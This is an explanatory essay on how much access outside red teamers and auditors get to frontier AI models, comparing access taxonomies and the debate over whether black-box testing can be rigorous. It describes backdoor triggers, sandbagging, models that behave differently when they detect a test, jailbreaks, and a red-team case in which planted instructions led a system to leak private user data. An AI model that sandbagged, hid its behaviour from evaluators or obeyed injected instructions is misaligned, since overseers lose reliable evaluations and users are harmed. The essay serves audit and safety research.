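# Black-box, grey-box and white-box access for red teamers of frontier AI models

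## How a language model is opened to outside testers

A large language model is a program that continues text. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine how it does this, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish their weights. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back.

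Many frontier AI developers let outside evaluators test or review a model, often before its release. One of an evaluator's tasks is red teaming, which means attacking or provoking a model to find harmful capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Red teamers' access ranges from an ordinary customer's account to the model's weights, with many arrangements in between. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations have typically run through an API, which gives access close to a customer's. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with something like an employee's access. The paper dates the first such assessment of a frontier developer to March 2026.

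### One request, from prompt to answer

A shop that sells cleaning products might run a help assistant on a frontier model. When a customer asks which cleaners they should never mix, the model receives the question after a system prompt, a block of instructions in which the operator (here the shop) sets the model's role and rules. Customers normally don't see this prompt. A developer or operator could let a red teamer read it, and a red teamer with an API account can usually write a new one.

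Next, a safety classifier may screen the text. This separate model scores inputs or outputs for harm and blocks those that score too high, and it could well block a question about toxic fumes. The customer sees at most a refusal. An outsider with more access could see the classifier's score, switch the classifier off, or test it on its own. Without any of these, a tester has trouble telling whether a refusal came from the classifier, the system prompt or the model's own training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists this among the limits of testing from outside.

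A customer uses a model together with its interface, filters and surrounding software. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this combination the "system" and reserves "model" for the neural network with its weights. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists all the components of the deployed system among the things outside scrutineers may need.

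Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". Each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer of the model transforms these lists in turn. The intermediate numbers for a particular input are called its activations. An outsider could read them, or alter them while the model runs. Researchers "ablate" a component by setting its values to zero or to their average, to see what the model does without it. Steering adds or suppresses a direction in the activations to push the model's behaviour a certain way.

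Bucknall and Trager point out that reading and altering a model's internals are separate permissions. A researcher can ablate a component without learning its values. A researcher can also train a probe (a small classifier that detects some feature in the activations) while the activations stay hidden on the developer's machines. Gradients give the direction in which to change each weight to improve the model on some objective. Answering a customer does not require them, so the developer has to run an extra computation to supply them.

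After the last layer the model has one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose only three tokens could open the reply: "Bleach" with a logit of 2, "Never" with 1 and "Sorry" with 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities, roughly −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 at temperature 1. The gaps between them match the gaps between the logits, so anyone who sees the log-probabilities knows the logits up to a constant. A tester who sees only text would need about eleven tries, on average, to get a reply that opens with "Sorry", while a tester who sees log-probabilities can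 get the probability of that opening from a single query. An API can report log-probabilities for tokens the user names, for the tokens the model actually produced, or for the few likeliest candidates at each position.

A sampling algorithm then picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next. A developer can also let testers control that algorithm and its temperature. At temperature 0, the algorithm always picks the token with the highest logit.

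Reasoning models use the same loop to write out their working before the answer, and the full text of that working is the raw reasoning trace. The post *what is reasoning* describes how this works in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, where the model emits a marker and a parser routes the text after it into a separate stream. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read that stream. Customers of OpenAI's closed models can choose how much effort goes into reasoning, according to the company's guide *Reasoning models*, but they do not get the raw text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only a summary, for safety reasons. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the Chat Completions API for its hosted models will not offer the raw trace for the time being.

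Last, a second classifier may screen the answer before the customer reads it. An outsider's options are the same as for the first.

A developer can also let outsiders test a different model from the one customers use. Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on data they choose. Over an API, they upload examples and can then use the resulting model without seeing its weights. Broader fine-tuning access also lets them supply the loss function, the formula that defines what the training rewards and penalises. Alternatively, the developer can provide a variant it has made itself, such as a checkpoint from partway through training or a "helpful-only" model that was not trained to refuse requests.

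### Permissions and colours

The idea of treating access as a list of separate permissions comes from Bucknall and Trager. Their taxonomy has five groups: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" group for training data, checkpoints, related models and documentation. They coded 66 safety papers against the list and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that different kinds of work needed different permissions, which a single scale from less access to more would have hidden. Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment (making a model behave as its users want) involved fine-tuning a model. Inspecting and modifying internals was mostly done in interpretability, the study of how a model produces its behaviour. Most evaluations of that period used only sampling.

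The older terms rank access on a scale from black-box to white-box, which Casper and colleagues borrowed from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs to a system and seeing its outputs, with no view of its internals. A tester with only this access can still develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and try it on the closed one. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Grey-box access gives a partial view beyond ordinary outputs, such as log-probabilities. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues also add two terms. "De facto white-box" access lets an evaluator run any process on the model through an interface that prevents copying the weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

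*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) suggests a rule of thumb that ranks types of access by how close they bring an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, resources aside. For their experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use a series of access levels instead of the black-, grey- and white-box categories. The lowest level is the output alone, the next is logits or log-probabilities, and the higher levels are the hidden layers, one at a time from the last back to the first.

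### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" into terms a contract could cite. It defines three levels of access, each of which includes the one below, and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock is also the lead author of the later paper on embedded assessments.

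Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with what the paper calls minimal information. Evaluators can query the model before release, get checkpoints and a helpful-only variant, read the raw reasoning traces, and switch the classifiers on and off. They also receive the system prompt, a list of the model's tools, and an outline of the hazardous topics in its training data.

AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can see log-probabilities and the classifiers' responses, choose the sampling algorithm, and fine-tune the model on their own unfiltered data. The developer also describes its internal testing methods in detail. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and logits. Evaluators can also fine-tune with a custom loss function and inspect the classifiers directly, and they receive a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports.

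Each level therefore combines how deep the evaluator can reach into the model with how much the developer tells the evaluator about it. The combination is slightly inconsistent, because AL1's "minimal" information includes the architecture and performance figures of the safety filters, which the same paper elsewhere classes as "substantial" disclosure.

Time is a third dimension of access, but it differs little between the levels. AL1 and AL2 both call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more than 20. Yet a developer could provide gradients for three days or a plain API for three months, and Charnock and colleagues say explicitly that companies need not offer the same level on every dimension. They allow that deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule, since log-probabilities give more reliable statistics from fewer samples. In general, though, they doubt that one dimension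 can replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) would be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the entire training set. Goyal and colleagues are more optimistic about substitution, but of different resources. They find that the number of queries and the computing power an auditor has can sometimes substitute for model access, depending on the task.

### Where the borders are disputed

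The schemes agree on the ends of the scale but differ on much of the middle, most clearly on raw reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues list these traces under black-box access. Hurel and colleagues say they draw on that taxonomy, yet their table puts raw traces in AL2, beside logits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts them under "model internals", together with activations and gradients. The most likely explanation is that some people sort by mechanism and group traces with answers because both are text the model outputs, while others sort by sensitivity and place traces higher because developers of closed models withhold them.

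The papers also disagree about where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues call it a white-box technique, which makes sense because it changes the weights. Hurel and colleagues put it in AL2. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning with custom data as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box, although the prose of the same paper includes fine-tuning in white-box access without this distinction. There are smaller disagreements too. One scheme puts the system prompt in AL1 and another puts it in AL2. Both schemes that use these levels include training data in AL3, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says white-box access typically excludes it.

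Tests described as "grey-box" in two reports can thus have little in common. Below, grey-box access covers log-probabilities, classifier scores and fine-tuning through an interface. White-box access covers reading and altering weights, activations and gradients, directly or through a secured interface. Where a colour label would be ambiguous, as it always is for reasoning traces, the specific permission is named instead.

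| Permission | What it exposes or allows | Usual tier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the API | Answers and refusals | Black-box |
| Writing the system prompt | Behaviour under other roles and rules | Black-box |
| Classifiers off, or a helpful-only model | Behaviour without filters or without trained refusals | Black-box |
| Raw reasoning trace | The full text before the answer | Disputed: black-box, AL2 or "internals" |
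| Logits, log-probabilities | How likely each possible next token was | Grey-box |
| Classifier scores | How close an input or output came to a block | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | Behaviour after further training | Disputed: grey-box or white-box |
| Fine-tuning with a custom loss | The same, with control over what training rewards | White-box |
| Activations and gradients | The computation itself; steering and ablation | White-box |
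| Weights | Everything above that concerns the model, plus copying if the evaluator holds them | White-box |
| Documents, data, internal results | How the developer built and tested the model | Outside the colour scheme |

### Three questions a red teamer may be asked

Which permission matters depends on what the developer or regulator wants to know. To measure what the model can do, for example, testers must get it to perform at its best, which is called elicitation. Safeguards can interfere by making the model refuse, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends testing variants with minimal safeguards. Sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms on a test, would also distort the results.

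Testers also examine whether the model tends to deceive, flatter, or cheat on its tasks when nobody is pushing it towards harm. Hurel and colleagues call this a propensity assessment. A helpful-only variant is poorly suited to this test because its tendencies may differ from those of the model that customers will use. Testers therefore want the ordinary model in a realistic setting. They also have to account for evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognises it is being tested and may act differently as a result.

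When testers want to know whether the safeguards hold, the right target is the deployed system with all its filters. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The RUSI report also lists human uplift evaluations, which measure how much a model would help malicious people carry out harmful tasks. These extend capability testing to a person and a model working together.

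The shop's assistant might refuse every question about toxic fumes, which would be a good result for the safeguards. The helpful-only version of the same model might answer them all in detail. Both findings can be true, but they don't show how the assistant would treat a customer who asked about something else.

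## The case that black-box testing cannot be rigorous

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and 20 colleagues argued that outside audits of AI systems needed more than an API. Governments had begun to build audits into AI policy, often without specifying what auditors should be able to see, and the researchers feared that black-box audits would become the norm by default. They also thought a poor audit could do harm by leading people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

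### Five limits of testing from outside

A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. Suppose someone has trained the shop's assistant to give dangerous mixing advice whenever a message contains a particular string of characters. The assistant will appear safe to a tester who never types that string. Casper and colleagues list backdoors like this one, jailbreaks and adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a system fail) among the failures that typical test sets miss.

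Black-box testers also cannot study a system's components separately, and they usually know little about its training data. If that data contained the questions from a chemistry test, the model may have memorised the answers. A tester who cannot check the data could mistake memorised answers for knowledge of chemistry.

Results can also be misleading because they depend on the inputs the tester chose. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the test in advance can make the results more misleading by correcting the outputs on the test cases without fixing the reasoning.

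Some laws require explanations of automated decisions, and black-box methods often get these explanations wrong. The most obvious method, asking a language model why it gave an answer, tends to produce reasons that don't match how the model reached that answer.

Finally, black-box testing does little to help developers fix the problems it finds. A tester who has only collected bad outputs can give the developer examples to train on, but training on them may leave the cause in place. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which researchers undid almost all of a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

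The limits on explanation and repair matter less to a red team than to an auditor who must account for a decision or recommend a fix. A tester can determine whether a jailbreak exists without knowing why it works.

### What deeper access adds

With gradients, an attacker can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. This is harder for language models than for image models, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Researchers have still found workable methods, some of which produce apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. An attacker with white-box access can also alter the model's activations directly, which can expose a failure before anyone has found an input that triggers it. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that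 human-written prompts are among the most effective, but they claim that white-box attacks find different failures.

They make a bolder claim for interpretability. If an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear, a black-box tester can only collect examples and look for a pattern. A white-box tester can also train a probe to detect, from the model's internal activations, which kind of user is speaking. If the probe fails, they argue, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way. But the test would rarely clear a capable model, which will almost certainly represent something the user has just told it. Even if the probe did fail, the auditor might only have trained a weak one.

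Fine-tuning helps auditors look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. These abilities matter most if the weights leak or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

Documents, data and code also help auditors. An auditor who learns that the training feedback came from an unrepresentative group of people knows which social biases to look for. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The developer's fine-tuning code can save an auditor weeks or months of setup, and the developer's internal test results show where further tests would be useful. The developer's staff can help too. After METR, an evaluation organisation, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods.

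### The argument in steps

Casper and colleagues never define rigour. The nearest they come is a remark about what regulators expect of audits, which can serve as the first premise:

1. Regulators want audits to provide trustworthy assessments of harm and accurate explanations of how a system behaves.
2. Auditors with only black-box access can try a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they cannot see how the system produces its outputs.
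3. They therefore miss some flaws, misjudge others, and often cannot explain the ones they find.
4. White-box access and outside-the-box information give auditors methods that reduce these failings, and developers can provide both without letting the weights leave their servers.
5. So when an audit calls for more scrutiny, the auditors should have more access.

The conclusion is a claim about degree, and the premises support it well. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, as do Casper and colleagues near the end, where they call white-box and thorough outside-the-box access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". That claim requires a threshold below which an audit is not rigorous, and they don't say what it is.

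Casper and colleagues spend most of the paper arguing that black-box tests miss some flaws, which is hard to dispute. They also argue that black-box tests cannot show that a flaw is absent, but they qualify this by saying that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything "without additional assumptions". A tester who assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts can still put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate, though this is weaker than showing that the flaw is absent.

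The third claim is that black-box access makes rigorous testing impossible. Casper and colleagues commit themselves to this claim, by using the word "necessary", for audits that rely on black-box access alone. They don't extend it to every black-box test, and they call the ability to query a system useful.

The nearest thing to a proof of the third claim comes from Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. The proof concerns models that behave safely until a hidden trigger appears in the input. The trigger appears in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and at least a fraction $\delta$ of real ones, and $L$ is the difference it makes to expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester draws $m$ test inputs at random, the worst-case expected error in the tester's estimate of real-world risk is at least

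$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test inputs but in half of real inputs, and has the largest possible effect on harm. After 1,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 0.11, which is large given that the maximum is 1.

Red teamers choose each prompt in light of the last answer rather than drawing inputs at random, and for them Srivastava proves a different bound, $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$. With the same numbers, it comes to about 0.00002, which is too small to matter. Srivastava gets a serious result against testers who adapt only by assuming that whoever deploys the model holds a secret key that activates behaviour no tester could feasibly find, so that proof is about sabotage. The paper's comparison with white-box testing also allows only the white-box evaluator to draw samples from real use, so it is hard to tell how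 much of the improvement comes from seeing inside the model.

### From missed flaws to a lack of rigour

One successful attack proves a flaw at any level of access. If the shop's AI assistant tells a tester how to make a toxic gas, reading the model's activations might explain the answer, but it wouldn't make the finding any more certain.

No level of access yet lets testers prove that a flaw is absent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified one model correctly with activation probes, and two once they could also train the models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors would escape even a detector with a complete description of the model. Casper and colleagues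 themselves say that it is not yet possible to understand in detail how the most advanced models work.

So missing some flaws can't be what makes an audit unrigorous, or no audit would be rigorous. What survives is an argument about clean results. When testers find nothing, a reader needs to know how likely they were to find the flaw if it was there. Call that chance $d$, and let $p$ be the probability of a flaw before the test. If the testers find nothing, the probability that the flaw is there anyway is

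$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If a flaw has a 30% prior probability of being present, a clean result from testers who would catch it half the time lowers that probability to about 18%. If they would catch it nine times in ten, the probability drops to about 4%. Neither result proves that the flaw is absent, but the two could justify different decisions about release.

The case for deeper access is that it raises $d$. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to expect this, but they survey methods and don't estimate $d$ for any level of access. The gain must also vary a great deal with the flaw. Skilled people with an API account may be quite likely to find a jailbreak that an ordinary customer could type, but they have almost no chance of guessing a secret trigger string. Black-box testing could therefore be rigorous for such jailbreaks while being close to worthless for secret triggers.

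Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, made roughly this argument in January 2026. They say that deeper access reduces false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that evaluators fail to detect. They expect more access, time and resources to reduce false positives too, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand the results better. They also suggest that black-box access (AL1) might suit a minor update to an existing model or a new model that poses low systemic risk. Their version of the argument is easier to defend than the 2024 title because it doesn't need a threshold.

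### When the model recognises the test

Even when testers try the right input, evaluation awareness may make the answer unrepresentative, because the model can behave differently when it recognises a test. More queries help testers find inputs they would otherwise miss, but they don't solve this problem if the model recognises every query as a test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this argument formally. Suppose one model behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If every test carries such signs, both models produce the same distribution of results, and no analysis of those results can tell them apart. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever the prompt made the test explicit. Its behaviour changed when the prompt conveyed the same purpose only implicitly.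 The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it doesn't measure how often one arises by accident. Santos-Grueiro maintains that behavioural tests are still informative, because they can find violations and show how a model behaves under the tested conditions, but they can't verify that it is aligned everywhere.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, makes the policy version of the argument. Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI systems. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes AVERI as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The paper covers only loss of control, meaning outcomes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. A model that can deceive and recognise a test might look harmless until its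 release. Its reasoning trace may reveal this, but researchers at Anthropic have found signs of evaluation awareness in activations that the trace did not mention.

Apollo Research and AVERI conclude that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box evaluation. This is a sensible precaution for tests of deception, but it is too strong as a general statement, because evaluation awareness mainly casts doubt on good behaviour and poor performance. If a model writes a working exploit during a test, it can write exploits, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

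They ask for three things. The first is a minimum standard of access, covering raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, variants with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. Not all of this is white-box access, despite the post's title. They also want outsiders to be able to use a developer's steering methods. Anthropic, for example, has suppressed internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to see how the models behave when they are less likely to identify a situation as a test.

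The broadest request is that outside evaluators get access functionally equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluations relied on. The company could refuse only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would allow equally good evaluations of loss of control.

Parity avoids having to decide in the abstract how much access is enough. A company that steered its model to get a trustworthy result can hardly say that steering has no value, and the exception puts the burden of proof on the company. But parity requires nothing of a company that never looks inside its own models. It could even give the company a reason not to start, so the separate minimum standard matters. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, although that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

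### How much confidence an audit can support

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which also has Brundage as first author, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on the link between access and confidence. Each level indicates how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions and which errors could remain. The levels apply to audits of whole companies, so they cover records, staff and computing hardware as well as models.

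| Level | Access to models | Typical length | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, with reasoning traces, logits and switchable classifiers | Weeks to a few months | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, with the ability to remove all safeguards | Months or more | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
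| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models | Several years | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings, with hardware checks | Continuous | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 report might state that in three weeks of API testing the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 they could add that they had reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The AAL-1 claim is narrow, but a black-box test can support it. It also meets the other demand Casper and colleagues made in 2024, that auditors disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results.

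The levels don't isolate the value of seeing inside a model, because time, money and access to the company also increase from one level to the next. Much of what the higher levels add is protection against a dishonest company. For instance, auditors would find a secret training run by accounting for the company's computing power, and reading the activations of the models it had disclosed wouldn't help. The levels therefore support the view that confidence depends on access, but they don't show how much of it comes from white-box access.

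*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as already achievable, AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible for the time being. It says that when the stakes are very high, someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to deceive its auditors wouldn't rely even on an AAL-3 result.

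## The case that testing through the deployed interface is enough

Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm audit firm ORCAA, soon replied to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She wrote that she had hoped to learn what she could do with more access, but she called all five of the limits of black-box audits listed in their paper wrong.

She accepts three of them as true but denies that they are flaws. Her main disagreement is about the purpose of an audit, because she wants to know whether a system is harming people, not how it works. She was still arguing with Kevin Frazier in *Scaling Laws* (2026) that context, not code alone, determines whether an AI system causes harm.

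Companies have an obvious interest in agreeing with O'Neil. Casper and colleagues note that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. But O'Neil's examples come from systems that make decisions about people, such as a health-care algorithm that treated Black patients badly. The case that interface testing is enough for frontier models has to be pieced together from her post and from writing that is mostly about other subjects.

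### O'Neil's five answers

Casper and colleagues say that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she gets all the historical data she can, from the company or through a regulator that insists on it, and looks at how the system treated real people. This is a strong answer for a decision system. Srivastava's bound for random testing, for instance, depends on a trigger that is rarer in test inputs than in real use, and an auditor who samples from real use has no such gap as long as the future resembles the past. The answer is much weaker for red teaming, because an unreleased model has no history and records of ordinary customers contain few of the inputs that a determined attacker will invent. O'Neil's data also goes beyond black-box access, since a tester with an API account can't see other people's conversations.

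O'Neil agrees that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately, but she says an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is a job for whoever fixes it. A red team checking safeguards can reason the same way. If the shop's help assistant refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas, it doesn't matter to the public whether the classifier or the model's training caused the refusal. But the result may no longer hold once the developer replaces the classifier.

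Her answer to misleading results is to use a battery of discrimination tests instead of one. If a system "consistently" passes them, she doesn't care about its reasoning. This is reasonable if the system can't tell an audit from an ordinary case, but a frontier model may be able to. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) recall the diesel scandal, in which a company's cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test. A model with evaluation awareness could pass a battery of tests in the same way.

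The last two answers apply to red teaming almost unchanged. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. She also thinks auditors shouldn't be paid to fix what they find, because that would give them a reason to look for fixable problems. At Microsoft, the AI red team already looks for risks while product teams develop the fixes, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

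Le Merrer and Tredan add that every extra fact an auditor takes from a company gives the company another opportunity to manipulate the audit. A red teamer who buys an ordinary account doesn't have to take the developer's word that the model under test is the one customers use. But Le Merrer and Tredan don't conclude that black-box audits are enough, and describe them as easy to manipulate and wasteful of queries. They want auditors to make a few more assumptions about the system, but as few as possible, and to have legal means of checking them.

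### Testing with the attacker's means

In security research, a threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. The typical outside attacker on an API model can send inputs and read outputs. According to the threat-model argument, a red teamer with the same access measures the real exposure, because that attacker couldn't exploit a flaw that requires access to the weights.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a model's failure under activation steering is not evidence of risk from end users unless attackers can modify activations. They want benchmarks to report vulnerability to prompts separately from vulnerability to internal changes.

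Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that researchers kept building sophisticated attacks on machine learning while actual attackers used simple tactics. In one case, people got fake web pages past a phishing detector with tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Much of the paper's evidence predates today's chatbots. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) called for threat models for language models that are more realistic than the white-box standard inherited from earlier work. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 practitioners, which found that research often gives attackers information they wouldn't usually have, but also that every threat model it examined does apply somewhere in practice.

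Bullwinkel and colleagues, who tested more than 100 Microsoft products, extend the argument to language models. They say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. In one operation, the team prompted a system in a less widely used language to identify its internal Python functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. The model's gradients alone wouldn't have revealed those functions. The team also warns that attacks developed on a bare model may fail against the finished product, which is a good reason to test the product whatever else one tests.

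The argument assumes that outside attackers have only the interface. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, describes API-only attacks as the more practical threat to many deployed systems, but notes that attackers may also have useful data and pre-trained models of their own. The argument therefore depends on how often attacks developed on open-weight models transfer to closed ones.

It also depends on testers trying as hard as attackers. Suppose one in 100,000 attack prompts gets past the safeguards. Testers who send 5,000 similar prompts have about a 5% chance of finding one that works, while attackers who send a million between them are almost certain to find one. The test then badly understates the exposure, even though testers and attackers have the same access. Casper and colleagues can reply that deeper access helps testers catch up, since they consider white-box audits more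 useful for finding problems even when customers will only have black-box access.

Some tests give the tester fewer options than a real attacker has. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an adversary who sends one prompt and sees one response. It leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns, which any customer could try. Testing only through a chat window would also be too narrow if API customers can write their own system prompts. To measure real exposure, a tester needs the widest access that any customer can get.

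*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) follows the opposite principle, that testers should assume the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, so that the test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. This principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Which principle to follow depends partly on how long attackers will remain ignorant of the system's design, and no test through an API can determine that.

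### States that no user can produce

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and found a representation of the board in its activations. Editing that representation shifted the model's predictions towards the new board, even in the 1,000 test cases where legal play couldn't reach that board. This is good evidence about how the model works, but if the model made a mistake on one of those boards, nobody playing a legal game would see it.

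The realism argument applies this worry to red teaming. If testers alter a model's activations and it then does something harmful, they may have put it in a state that no user could produce. Mishra and colleagues offer a proof. Let $r$ be the activation that a layer would otherwise produce at some token, $v$ the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. The steered activation is

$$\tilde r = r + \lambda v$$

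A model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite set of points in the continuous space of activations. Under assumptions they consider practical, Mishra and colleagues prove that the steered activation $\tilde r$ almost surely matches none of these points. The proof covers steering vectors made by a common method, which subtracts the model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on another. If someone chooses the steering vector $v$ so that $\tilde r$ does match one of the points, the activations almost surely diverge again at the next token. The proof does not cover quantised models, in which developers have rounded the numbers to save memory.

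The realism argument depends on the claim that no prompt would lead to the same harmful behaviour, but the theorem shows only that no prompt can exactly reproduce the steered state. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for later work. By the same reasoning, a vector far too small to change a word of the answer would also put the model in a state that no prompt can produce, so an unreachable state doesn't imply unreachable behaviour. In their experiments, prompts with 32 or more examples of harmful answers got a small Llama model past its refusals, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones.

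Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, suggest that a more useful test is whether an edit activates hidden pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. They find that common ways of editing activations often push them away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because later layers ignore the change. At other times it activates hidden pathways, and a harmful answer that came through one of these could be an artefact of the edit. The argument therefore depends on how common such artefacts are, and early results vary by model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found almost no sign of such artefacts in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but flagged about 30% of the successful edits in one test on Qwen2.5-7B as possible cases. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*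 (2026) reports that edits to a Gemma 3 model stayed within the natural range.

Researchers who alter a model's activations aren't always simulating an attacker who could do the same. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explicitly excludes attackers with access to the model's internal states from its threat model. The researchers perturb those states to prepare the model for jailbreaks and hidden triggers that nobody has found yet, and they clip the changes to the range of normal activations to reduce the risk of irrelevant ones. Their method assumes that internal failures can stand in for failures on unknown inputs, and the realism argument casts doubt on that assumption.

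Mishra et al. and Grant et al. are concerned with activations, so the version of the argument about altered weights is a reconstruction. The argument would be that fine-tuning creates a different model, which customers who can't fine-tune will never use. It fails where the developer sells fine-tuning, because customers can then make such models themselves. It also doesn't apply to reading activations, which leaves the model unchanged.

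### How evaluators spend their time

An outside evaluator may have a handful of staff and a few weeks. If only one of them can interpret activations, the team might find more by prompting patiently. This argument about resources is also pieced together from sources that each make part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say gradient-based methods take a lot of computing power and advise red teams to put simple techniques first. Le Merrer and Tredan say white-box methods have to be tailored to each system, which could take too many resources when systems change quickly.

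Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), defend prompting as a kind of behavioural science. They point out that by studying only inputs and outputs, researchers discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem before answering. They argue that if people met an intelligent alien species, playing simple card games with it would teach them things that dissecting it would not.

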